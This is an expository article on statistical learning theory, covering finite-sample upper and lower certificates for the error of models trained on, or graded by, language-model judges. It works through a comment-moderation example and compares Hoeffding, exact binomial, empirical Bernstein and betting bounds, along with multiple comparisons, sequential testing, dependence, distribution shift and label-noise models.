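# Finite-sample certificates for learning from language-model labels and judgments

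## What is being certified, and against what

Large language models now do much of the labelling and grading that people once did for machine learning. A language model reads an input, or another model's output, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train other models or to decide whether a model is fit for release. The verdicts are cheap and quick to produce, but some are wrong. A finite-sample certificate is a bound on the resulting error that a developer computes from a limited sample and that holds with a stated probability. Its form comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will do on new cases.

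### A model that moderates comments

Suppose a website lets readers comment on articles. The operator writes a rule, "remove personal attacks", and gives it to a language model together with each new comment. The model returns "remove" or "allow". A language model that labels inputs or grades outputs in place of a person is called a *judge*.

Real platforms work this way. In 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* described a procedure in which GPT-4 reads a written policy and labels examples without seeing the labels people gave them. Policy experts then study the mismatches and clarify the policy. Reddit has tested a more autonomous version in over 700 communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). There, language models decide whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule, and moderators can let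 them remove it without a person reviewing the decision first.

*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, in The Decoder, reports that language models took over about half of all human moderation requests at Meta in 2025. In the company's tests, the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human moderators. Employees who complained to the Guardian describe systems that miss nuance and take down posts that should stay (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true. Meta's figure is hard to use because the company's statement, as quoted, gives neither the sample size nor who decided what counted as a mistake.

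The website's operator can use the judge's labels in two other ways. The first is to train a small, cheap model on a batch of them, because calling a large model on every comment is expensive. OpenAI suggested doing the same with GPT-4's predictions. A model trained on a judge's labels is called a *student*.

The other use is grading. Suppose the website also runs an assistant that drafts replies for its users. The judge reads each draft, and the operator takes the share it marks "remove" as the assistant's failure rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice for mostly treating such verdicts as the truth, which they call "blind trust".

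### Target, risk and observed error

A judge's errors are measured against the *target*, the labelling that gives every possible comment the answer the designer would want. The target differs from the text of the rule, because the text may fit several labellings. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of the comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" under an instruction to label comments toxic or safe. If the designer means only literal insults to count as toxic, the right label is "safe". A judge that also applies the instruction to sarcastic attacks will return "toxic". That label is an error against the target, even though the judge correctly applied one possible reading of the instruction.

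Write f for the target and h for any other way of labelling comments, and let X be a new comment drawn from the stream P that the website will actually receive. The *risk* of h is its probability of disagreement with the target:

risk(h) = P[h(X) ≠ f(X)].

Nobody can observe this number, since it refers to all the comments that might arrive, but the operator can observe a frequency. If people supply the target's labels for N comments and h gets k of them wrong, the *observed error* is k/N.

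*Supervision risk* here means the probability that a model that learns from a judge, or is graded by one, departs from the target on a new input. For the student, this is the chance that it mislabels the next comment. For the reply assistant, it is the chance that the designer would want its next draft removed. This is not an established term. Anahtarci calls this probability risk, and Feng and colleagues call it the true failure rate, which they contrast with the failure rate that the judge reports.

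Those two rates can be far apart. Suppose 10 percent of the assistant's drafts are bad, and the judge flags 80 percent of the bad drafts and 15 percent of the good ones. It then flags 8 + 13.5 = 21.5 percent of all drafts, more than twice the true rate. A judge can also report the right failure rate but be a poor guide to which drafts failed. If it flags 55 percent of the bad drafts and 5 percent of the good ones, it reports 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 percent, which is the true rate, but mislabels 9 percent of all drafts.

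### Student, judge and target on ten comments

When a student is involved, there are three pairs to compare: student against judge, judge against target, and student against target. It is not always clear which pair a reported "accuracy" refers to. In the table below, the designer wants only literal insults removed, the judge also removes sarcasm, and the student has learned to copy the judge perfectly.

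| | Comment | Target | Judge | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are an idiot. | remove | remove | remove |
| 2 | Thanks, this fixed my problem. | allow | allow | allow |
| 3 | That was a brilliant move, genius. | allow | remove | remove |
| 4 | Only a moron would buy this phone. | remove | remove | remove |
| 5 | I disagree with the second paragraph. | allow | allow | allow |
| 6 | Oh good, another expert has arrived. | allow | remove | remove |
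| 7 | What time does the match start? | allow | allow | allow |
| 8 | Well done, you nearly read the headline. | allow | remove | remove |
| 9 | Shut up, you clown. | remove | remove | remove |
| 10 | How brave to post this without checking. | allow | remove | remove |

The student and the judge agree on every row, so their observed disagreement is 0 out of 10. The judge disagrees with the target on comments 3, 6, 8 and 10, so the student does too, and its observed error is 4 out of 10. A developer who tests the student on fresh comments labelled by the same judge will record a perfect score. Training the student on another million of the judge's labels would not change it, because it already reproduces them.

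Disagreeing with the judge can even reduce the student's error against the target. Allowing comment 3 would have lowered that error to 3 out of 10, while allowing comment 1 instead would have raised it to 5 out of 10. The student would have disagreed with the judge once in either case, so its rate of agreement with the judge doesn't show whether its error fell or rose.

The comparisons also differ in cost. Anyone who can query the judge can measure the student against it on as many fresh comments as the budget allows. Measuring either one against the target takes people who know what the designer wants, and their time can be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a collection of 510 contracts, labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, at an estimated cost of about two million dollars. This is why developers often measure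 agreement with the judge and hope that it stands in for the other two comparisons.

Classical learning theory did not need to distinguish these comparisons. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the setting later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the target and the distribution of examples are fixed and the learner sees the target's own labels. A class of rules is learnable if an efficient procedure finds, with high probability, a rule that rarely disagrees with the target.

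In Valiant's model, the labels could come from a human expert, a database or a deduction system, and they were correct by definition. This no longer holds when a judge supplies them. If the judge labels consistently and the other conditions hold, the PAC argument can still show that the student will come close to the judge's labelling, but it gives no reason to think that the student will come close to the target. Anahtarci also notes that the same sentence now both specifies the task and, through the judge, produces the labels, so any ambiguity in the sentence carries over into the labels, and more labels from the same source do not resolve it.

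### What the probability in a certificate refers to

The table counts observed errors on only ten comments, so a certificate has to allow for chance agreement. A student that disagrees with the judge on a quarter of all comments would still match it on every comment in about one in eighteen random samples of ten, since 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.056.

In the case of an upper bound, the developer fixes in advance a procedure that turns any sample S into a number u(S). The number is a certificate for a risk R if

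P[R ≤ u(S)] ≥ 1 − δ.

The *failure probability* δ is the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound is false. The *confidence level* is 1 − δ, or 95 percent when δ = 0.05. The sample is random, and so are the judge's answers if it generates them randomly. The target, the rule's wording, the judge, the model under test and the stream of future comments stay fixed.

Two assumptions usually go untested. The first is that the sample comes from the same distribution as the comments the system will later process. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which bounds a judge's risk, states this condition and allows the distribution to include adversarial prompts. But if users invent a new style of insult after the sample is drawn, the certificate does not cover it. The second assumption is that the people who labelled the sample gave the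 target's labels rather than following their own interpretation.

The 95 percent probability applies to the procedure. Once the operator has drawn a sample and computed a bound, say u = 0.12, nothing random remains, and the student's risk either is at most 0.12 or is not. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, asked whether the probability applies to a particular computed interval and replied that "The answer is obviously in the negative". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, quote him and call the belief that it does the fundamental confidence fallacy. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* finds this belief widespread even among people with long experience and substantial education.

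A procedure could ignore the comments, roll a twenty-sided die, and report "risk at most 0" if the die shows a one and "risk at most 1" otherwise. The report would be true at least 95 percent of the time, so the procedure would meet the definition with δ = 0.05. Yet anyone who sees the result knows that a bound of 1 is certainly true but uninformative, which statisticians call *vacuous*, and that a bound of 0 is almost certainly false. Morey and colleagues use a similar example, a procedure that returns either the whole number line or an empty interval.

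An operator with a single certificate knows only that either the bound holds or something improbable has happened. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this as an objection to Neyman's theory when it was new. To put a probability on this student's risk, the operator would need a prior, an opinion about the risk held before seeing the data. The weaker statement is often enough for setting policy. An operator who certifies a new student every week at δ = 0.05, each time on a fresh sample, will issue on average at most 2.6 false certificates a year, whatever the students are like.

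### Scores, stated confidence and error bars

A benchmark score is the observed error rate or accuracy on one fixed set of questions. The score alone doesn't show how much it could vary with a different sample of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues note that benchmark reports rarely account for this uncertainty. The omission matters more for smaller test sets, and specialised ones are often small. Bowyer and colleagues mention one with 75 competitions and another averaging 55 examples per task.

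A language model judge can also state its confidence. Asked how sure it is about comment 3, it may answer "95 out of 100". The model generates that number for a single comment, and no sampling argument connects it to how often the model is right. A judge that misreads the rule could still state 95 for all four sarcastic comments. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model's stated confidence from the true error rate among its high-confidence answers, and certifies only the error rate, using questions with known answers.

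The usual error bar comes closest to a certificate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of an average of independent observations approaches a bell curve as their number grows. Its guarantee is therefore asymptotic, meaning that it is exact only in the limit of an infinite sample. The formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 for student against judge in the table, because the interval's width depends on the observed variation and ten matches out of ten show none. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time.

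That shortfall is an average over true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. A certificate's guarantee must hold at every accuracy, including those near 0 or 1, where the formula does worst. Bowyer and colleagues recommend approximate or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which they find too wide in practice. That seems sensible for everyday reporting, but someone who issues a certificate accepts the extra width to get a guarantee that holds at the actual sample size.

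### Upper and lower certificates

An *upper certificate* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error is at most u. An operator wants this guarantee before deploying a model. Feng and colleagues obtain theirs by testing the hypothesis that a model's true failure rate is at or above some tolerance. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies that the rate is below the tolerance. In their main example, people label 100 responses and a language-model judge labels 10,000.

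An upper certificate against the target needs a *human-labelled sample*, that is, inputs whose target labels people have supplied. If the designer's intentions were the exact reverse of f, with "remove" and "allow" swapped, the comments, the judge's labels and the student's labels would all stay the same. But the student's risk under f and its risk under the reversed target add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more, and no upper bound below one half can be true for both. An operator may rule out the reversed target by assuming that the judge is usually right. The certificate then depends entirely on that assumption, which only labels from people can test.

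A *lower certificate* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case error is at least c. Anahtarci constructs one that needs no human labels. It uses an *audit sample* of comments, drawn from the deployment stream and set aside for this purpose, and the probabilities that the judge gives to "remove" and "allow" on each comment. If the judge gives both labels substantial probability on many comments, and its supervision provides no information about which reading the designer holds, then no student can do well under every candidate target, so the worst-case error has a lower bound. The audit does not test the second condition, which is an assumption about the source of the labels.

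The value c is a worst-case value, so it refers to the candidate target on which the student does worst, and the student may do better on the designer's actual target. An operator who happened to train on the right reading could have zero error even with a lower certificate of 0.2. A lower certificate of zero does not rule out error either. Anahtarci warns that it can arise because the judge detects little ambiguity, because the audit sample was too small, or because the judge assigns almost no probability to a reading the designer may well have meant.

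## How sample size and confidence level set the width of a guarantee

An upper certificate adds a margin to the observed error rate, and a lower certificate subtracts one. This margin, the *radius*, depends on the number of comments in the sample, the failure probability δ, and the inequality used to compute it. The choice of inequality can change the radius substantially. If the website's student makes no errors on 100 human-labelled comments, one standard inequality gives an upper bound of 12.2 percent on its risk at 95 percent confidence, and another gives 3.0 percent.

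### Hoeffding's inequality

The looser figure comes from a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let R be the student's risk. Each of n independently drawn comments scores 1 if the student gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and the average score, R̂, is the observed error. The upper bound R̂ + t is false only if R̂ is more than t below R, so we need to show that this rarely happens.

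For any λ > 0, the shortfall R − R̂ reaches t exactly when exp(λn(R − R̂)) reaches exp(λnt). A nonnegative quantity can't often exceed a large multiple of its mean (Markov's inequality), so

P[R − R̂ ≥ t] ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λn(R − R̂))].

Because the comments are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n factors, one per comment. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever distribution the scores have between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most exp(−λnt + nλ²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the one-sided radius

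√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives the inequality in this one-sided form. An operator who wants both an upper and a lower bound can split δ equally between them, which makes the radius √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives this two-sided form. With 100 comments and δ = 0.05, the one-sided radius is 0.122 and the two-sided radius is 0.136.

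The radius is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the sample. A radius of 0.122 takes 100 comments, 0.061 takes 400, and 0.031 takes 1,600. The failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm, so reducing it widens the radius slowly. With 100 comments, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the one-sided radius from 0.122 to 0.163. Making δ a million times smaller than 0.05 would multiply the 0.122 radius by about 2.4.

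### The exact bound for counts of errors

Hoeffding's factor exp(λ²/8) has to be large enough for every distribution of scores, including that of a student that is wrong half the time, whose scores have the largest possible variance, 1/4. If a student errs on only 1 percent of comments, its scores have a variance of about 0.01, so its observed error fluctuates far less than the inequality allows for.

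When each comment is either right or wrong, the operator can avoid this slack, because the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution whose probabilities a computer can calculate directly. The exact bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the largest risk R at which k or fewer errors would have probability at least δ. If k = 0, that probability is (1 − R)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which gives the 3.0 percent above for 100 comments.

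The gap widens as the tolerance gets stricter. If the operator sees no errors, certifying a risk below 1 percent takes 299 comments with the exact bound and 14,979 with Hoeffding's. With no errors, the exact bound shrinks roughly as 3/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks as 1/√n.

Among valid bounds that depend only on the error count and never fall as it rises, the exact bound is the smallest. Suppose another such bound gives a value v after k errors, where v is below the exact bound u. If the true risk lies strictly between v and u, k or fewer errors occur with probability greater than δ. Whenever that happens, the other bound is at most v and therefore below the true risk. It fails with probability greater than δ, so it is not a valid certificate. With right-or-wrong scores and a sample size fixed in advance, the operator should use the exact bound. Hoeffding's radius is still useful for planning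 because the operator can calculate it before collecting data.

### Graded scores and the variance

The exact bound does not cover scores that take values between 0 and 1, such as a grade for how unsuitable a drafted reply is. Hoeffding's inequality does, but it ignores how tightly the grades cluster. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.05, so that their variance V is 0.0025, a hundredth of the worst case. If the operator knew V, an older result, Bennett's inequality, would give the radius

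√(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n),

or 0.022 for 100 drafts, against Hoeffding's 0.122.

The operator doesn't know V, but can estimate it from the sample. Maurer and Pontil show that the sample standard deviation falls short of the true one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)) with probability at most δ. They put the resulting upper limit on the variance into Bennett's inequality and divide δ between the two steps. Writing Vₙ for the sample variance, the result is the *empirical Bernstein* radius:

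√(2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Having to estimate the variance widens the guarantee considerably at the sample sizes people usually label by hand. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the overall effect relatively small, which is fair for large samples. In the example with 100 drafts, the radius is 0.022 with a known variance and 0.101 with an estimated one. The second term, which doesn't depend on the variance, accounts for 0.087 of the 0.101. With 10,000 drafts, the radius with an estimated variance is 0.002, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's.

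Empirical Bernstein bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance is low and the sample is large. If 5 percent of the scores are errors, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter at about 190 comments. If half are errors, Hoeffding's is tighter at every sample size.

### Betting against a candidate risk

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct their intervals from bets. To test whether the risk could be some value m, the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, before each comment, that the student will label it correctly. The odds make the bet fair if the risk is m. If the operator stakes half the money each time, a correct label multiplies the total by 1 + 0.5m/(1 − m), and an error halves it.

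If the risk is m, the expected change in the money is zero, and the probability that the money ever grows to 1/δ times the starting sum is at most δ. So at δ = 0.05, the operator can exclude every m for which the money has grown twentyfold. After 100 correct labels, this excludes every risk above 5.7 percent.

Betting all the money each time would exclude every risk above 3.0 percent, which matches the exact bound, but a single error would then lose all the money and leave a vacuous bound. The table gives one-sided upper bounds at δ = 0.05.

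| Errors observed | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Half-stake bet | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 12.2% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 of 100 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 8.9% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 53.9% | 55.2% | 66.9% | 52.6% |

The half-stake bet does badly in the last row because it keeps staking heavily on a student that is wrong half the time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let each stake depend on the results so far, which adapts the bets to the variance without a separate estimate of it. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, so better stakes can improve on them. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the adaptive intervals are much narrower than both the Hoeffding and empirical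 Bernstein intervals. They are a good default for graded scores, though they take more computation and can change if the same scores arrive in a different order.

### Small samples in simulated evaluations

Many evaluations use fewer than 100 items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares confidence interval methods at this scale. For right-or-wrong scores, the simulations drew 2,000 samples for each combination of sample size, from 15 to 100 items, and true pass rate, with twelve values from 2 to 98 percent. The main measure was coverage, the share of samples whose 95 percent interval contains the true rate.

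The exact interval covered the true rate in 97.6 percent of samples on average and 95.0 percent in the worst combination. The Wilson interval, which applies the normal approximation at each candidate rate rather than at the observed one, covered it in 95.3 percent on average and 90.8 percent in the worst case. The usual central-limit interval and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, both fell to 16.6 percent in the worst case. Much of this drop comes from samples without errors, for which both methods return an interval of zero width. At a true error rate of 2 percent, 74 percent of samples of 15 items contain no error.

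Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. But a certificate needs the exact interval, which was only about 10 percent wider than Wilson's on average.

The results are worse for continuous scores between 0 and 1. None of the ten methods in Arawjo's comparison had worst-case coverage above 91 percent, including the recommended one, a t-interval on transformed scores. The comparison did not include Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein or betting intervals, which have guaranteed coverage for such scores. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. The bounds in the table are valid without such a cutoff, but with very few items they are too wide to be useful.

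### Several claims from one sample

A certificate with δ = 0.05 covers a single claim that the operator fixed before seeing the sample. If the operator makes several claims, the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. This limit, called the *union bound*, holds however the claims depend on one another, so the operator can use the same 100 comments for all of them.

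An operator who makes ten claims with a joint δ of 0.05 can give each claim a δ of 0.005. More generally, splitting δ equally among K claims makes the one-sided Hoeffding radius for each claim √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)). For ten claims and n = 100, the radius rises from 0.122 to 0.163, and the exact upper bound on the error rate after no observed errors rises from 3.0 to 5.2 percent.

The same division of δ is needed when a conclusion requires two estimates to hold at once. In one audit, Anahtarci splits a δ of 0.10 equally between two such estimates, which raises the radius at 100 inputs from 0.122 to 0.136. An operator can instead give a larger share of δ to the estimate with the smaller sample.

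Choosing among candidates after seeing the data also uses up δ, even if the operator reports only one. Suppose the operator tries 20 prompts for the judge on the same 100 human-labelled comments and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Suppose also that the judge's true error rate is 10 percent under every prompt. For any single prompt, the exact bound is below 10 percent only if the judge makes four errors or fewer, which has a probability of 2.4 percent. But if the errors under different prompts are independent, at least one prompt does this well in 38 percent of samples, and the operator then issues a false certificate. Giving each prompt a twentieth of δ reduces this to less than 4 percent.

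The division has to count every prompt the operator could have kept. It also has to count every threshold the operator could have chosen, such as the stated confidence above which the website accepts the judge's label. An operator who picks the best of 50 thresholds has 50 candidates. Anahtarci avoids this choice by fixing a range of thresholds in advance and reporting the result at each. Conformal methods account for the choice of threshold in their coverage guarantee.

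Often there is no list of candidates to count. An operator who reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt could have written any number of other prompts. The simplest remedy is to split the sample, using one part to choose the prompt and the other to certify it. Because the operator chooses the prompt without seeing the second part, the certificate can use all of δ. Training a model raises the same problem on a larger scale, and PAC-Bayes bounds are one way to certify a model on its own training data.

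Splitting the sample evenly, with one half used to choose a candidate and the other to certify it, multiplies Hoeffding's radius by √2. Dividing δ among K candidates and using the full sample increases the radius by less if K is below 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05. With more candidates, splitting gives the smaller radius. But the operator can use the second half only once. If the operator edits the prompt after seeing an unsatisfactory certificate, the second half has influenced the choice of prompt and no longer counts as fresh data for certifying it.

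### Looking at the results as they arrive

An operator who pays for labels one at a time will want to stop as soon as the result is good enough, but the bounds for a fixed sample size do not allow this. Suppose the operator wants to certify an error rate below 10 percent and the true rate is exactly 10 percent. The exact bound first drops below 10 percent at 29 comments with no errors, 46 with one error, or 61 with two.

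An operator who checks only once, after 29 comments, issues a false certificate with probability 4.7 percent. If the operator continues after each failed check, that probability rises to 7.2 percent with a second check at 46 comments and 9.0 percent with a third at 61, even though each check alone would issue a false certificate with probability below 5 percent. With no limit on the number of checks, the operator is certain to issue a false certificate eventually.

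A union bound over the planned looks would fix this if the operator knew how many there would be. The betting method works without a plan because its guarantee bounds the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/δ. The operator can recompute the bound after every comment and stop at any point, for any reason. A sequence of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ is called a *confidence sequence*, and its guarantee is *anytime-valid*. Anahtarci recommends such methods for auditors who choose the sample size as they go.

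In the example, the half-stake bet needs 56 comments without an error to certify an error rate below 10 percent, compared with 29 for the exact bound. But with the bet, the operator can keep labelling if an error turns up.

### Dependent comments and finite pools

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Suppose the operator samples ten whole threads of ten comments each. A student that misreads sarcasm may get most of a sarcastic thread wrong and none of a friendly one. In the extreme case, it gets each thread entirely right or entirely wrong, so the 100 comments amount to ten independent observations. A sample without errors then certifies an error rate of at most 25.9 percent, whereas treating the comments as independent would give 3.0 percent. Running the student several times on the same comments does not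 add independent observations either.

The betting method relies on a condition slightly weaker than independence, which is that each score has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were. Comments from one thread violate this condition too, because an error on one sarcastic reply makes an error on the next more likely.

The operator can avoid this problem by drawing each comment at random from the whole stream, which makes the draws independent even though the stream consists of threads. An operator who has only whole threads of equal length can treat each thread's error rate as a single score between 0 and 1 and use the number of threads, rather than comments, as the sample size.

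Drawing comments from a fixed pool without putting them back also makes the draws dependent, but this dependence helps because each draw leaves less of the pool unknown. Hoeffding's radius therefore remains valid but is wider than necessary, as Anahtarci notes about an audit of this type. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give tighter betting intervals for this case. If the operator checks 100 comments from a pool of 200 and finds no errors, an exact calculation certifies at most four errors in the pool, or 2.0 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for an unlimited stream. The certificate applies only to the pool, and extending it to next month's comments requires a further assumption.

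### When the deployment stream changes

That further assumption is that future comments have the same distribution as the sampled ones. If they don't, the operator can still save part of the guarantee by limiting how much the distribution changes. Let P be the distribution that the operator sampled from and Q the one that the student meets later. Their *total-variation distance* γ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

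γ = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The comments that the student gets wrong form one such event, E. Its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most γ, so

risk under Q = Q(E) ≤ P(E) + γ ≤ u + γ,

where u is the certificate for P. The second inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, as before. A lower bound on the error falls by at most γ for the same reason.

Suppose a new style of insult comes to make up 5 percent of the stream and the other 95 percent stays as it was. Then γ is at most 0.05, and a certificate of 3.0 percent becomes 8.0 percent. The student's risk comes close to this limit if it gets every new insult wrong. If it handles the new insults as well as the old ones, its risk does not change. The operator can't know which is the case without labelling some of the new insults.

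The argument also requires the target to stay the same. If the designer changes the policy on sarcasm, the student's risk can jump even though the comments, and therefore γ, have not changed.

In practice γ is usually a guess. Comparing old and new comments can reveal that the stream has changed, but the definition covers every possible event, and for free text no realistic sample can rule out a difference in all of them. More human labels from the old stream reduce u but not γ. If γ is 0.05, the operator cannot certify a risk below 5 percent for the new stream without sampling from it.

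## Bounding the error of a model trained on a language model's labels

The website's operator has trained a student on the judge's labels and wants an upper certificate for the student's risk. The operator can measure the student's disagreement with the judge almost exactly. The relationship between this disagreement and the student's risk depends on which inputs the judge mislabels, and the available bounds differ mainly in what they assume about those mistakes.

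### Adding the two disagreement rates

If the student agrees with the judge on a comment and the judge agrees with the target, the student is right. Every error by the student therefore involves a disagreement between student and judge or between judge and target. Writing s, j and f for the labels of the student, the judge and the target,

P[s(X) ≠ f(X)] ≤ P[s(X) ≠ j(X)] + P[j(X) ≠ f(X)].

This is the triangle inequality, so it holds whatever mistakes the judge makes. To turn it into a certificate, the operator bounds each term on the right from that term's own sample, with failure probability δ/2, and adds the two bounds. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

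Suppose the student disagrees with the judge on 5 percent of 2,000 fresh comments, and the judge is wrong on 4 percent of 200 human-labelled ones. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the two bounds, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the disagreement rate by 0.080 and the judge's error rate by 0.136, so the student's risk is at most 0.216. But the operator could also run the student on the 200 human-labelled comments. If it gets 7 percent of them wrong, a single Hoeffding bound using all of δ puts its risk at no more than 0.157.

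| Comparison | Observed | Hoeffding | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student against judge, 2,000 comments | 5% | 8.0% | 6.05% |
| Judge against target, 200 comments | 4% | 13.6% | 7.73% |
| Two-step bound on the student's risk | 9% | 21.6% | 13.8% |
| Direct bound on the student's risk, 200 comments | 7% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The direct test does better partly because it doesn't divide δ and partly because the triangle inequality is loose. With only two labels, the student must be right on any comment where it disagrees with a wrong judge label, yet the inequality counts each such comment twice. If these comments make up a share b of the stream, the student's risk is the sum of the two rates minus 2b. Here the risk would be 5 + 4 − 2 × 1 = 7 percent. Collecting more judge labels doesn't help much, because the exact two-step bound stays above 12 percent however many there are.

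In the two-step certificate, the two samples are random, and the student, judge and target are fixed. The judge must use the same model, prompt and settings in both samples. The student's training comments can't serve as the first sample, because the student was fitted to the judge's labels on them. The operator also assumes, without testing, that both samples represent future comments and that people supplied the target's labels.

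The two-step route is useful when the operator can't run the student on the human-labelled comments, perhaps because another company holds them and has released only the judge's error count. It also suits an operator with many students, because the bound on the judge's error concerns one fixed judge and the operator can reuse it for every student, including any trained later. The operator can even train students on the human-labelled comments, which would invalidate a direct test of those students on the same comments.

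A direct test has to divide δ among all the students. Suppose each student has the observed rates above and the operator has 100,000 judge-labelled comments. For ten students, the exact bounds are 12.9 percent for the two-step route and 13.0 percent for the direct test. For 100 students, they are 13.0 and 14.9 percent.

### If the judge's mistakes were random

The triangle inequality can't certify that a student is more accurate than its judge. Learning theory bounds the student's error rate below the judge's by assuming that label errors are random. In Angluin and Laird's 1988 model, each label flips with the same probability ρ, below one half, regardless of the comment's content.

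Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives the consequence from two cases. The student disagrees with a label if the label is right and the student is wrong, which has probability (1 − ρ) × risk, or if the label is flipped and the student is right, which has probability ρ × (1 − risk). Adding these gives

disagreement = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × risk.

If ρ = 0.04 and the student disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of 0.05, its risk is 0.01/0.92, or about 1.1 percent, while the triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 9 percent. Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the student that disagrees least with the noisy labels also has the lowest risk, so more labels bring the student closer to the target.

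Noise does slow this down. A perfect student disagrees with a share ρ of the labels, and a student with risk ε or more disagrees with at least ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ). To tell them apart, the operator has to estimate every candidate's disagreement to within half of the gap ε(1 − 2ρ). By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over N candidate rules, one of which is the target, this takes

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

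labels. With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 22,000 labels at ρ = 0.1, 56,000 at 0.25, 350,000 at 0.4 and 35 million at 0.49.

The formula is useless as a certificate for a neural network. A student with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that the formula requires nearly 900 billion labels even without noise. But the factor 1 − 2ρ also matters when the operator tests a single finished student, because solving for the risk divides the radius by this factor. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time therefore makes the radius five times as wide.

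Judges rarely flip both labels equally often. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that the factor then becomes 1 minus the sum of the two flip rates. A related formula uses the *balanced error*, the average of the student's error rates on "remove" comments and on "allow" comments. Let α be the share of the judge's "remove" labels that are wrong, and γ the share of its "allow" labels that are wrong. If the student's label is independent of the judge's among comments with the same true label, then

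balanced error against target = (balanced error against judge − (α + γ)/2) / (1 − α − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − α − γ) can be large even for a fairly accurate judge. Suppose 10 percent of comments deserve removal, and the judge flags 80 percent of those and 15 percent of the rest. It mislabels 15.5 percent of all comments, but 63 percent of its "remove" labels are wrong because few comments deserve removal. The factor is 2.9, so the operator needs about eight times as many comments for the same radius. At α + γ = 1, the judge's labels carry no information about the target, so no sample is large enough.

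The operator also needs to know the noise rates. Diochnos notes that if the target is among the candidates, the lowest rate at which any candidate disagrees with the noisy labels approaches ρ as the sample grows, so the operator can estimate ρ from those labels alone. For unequal flip rates, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) also assumes that each class has some inputs nobody could confuse with the other class. Both methods avoid human labels by assuming that the flips are random, but the operator still needs human labels to test that assumption.

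### Judges repeat their mistakes

When the labels come from another model, some inputs get the wrong label every time, as *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out, so the errors are not random noise. In the ten-comment example, the student copied all four of the judge's mistakes, and its disagreement with the judge was 0. Putting that disagreement and ρ = 0.4 into the random-noise formula gives a risk of −2, which is impossible. An operator who instead estimated ρ from the lowest disagreement would get 0 and conclude that the student was perfect.

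The 200 human-labelled comments allow a sharper test of whether the judge's mistakes are random flips. Suppose the judge gets 8 comments wrong, the student gets 14 wrong, and the two disagree on 10. The student then made 6 of the same mistakes as the judge and 8 others. If the judge's mistakes were random flips, the student would be no more likely to err on those 8 comments than on any others. At an error rate of 7 percent, the probability of it getting six or more of them wrong would be about three in a million.

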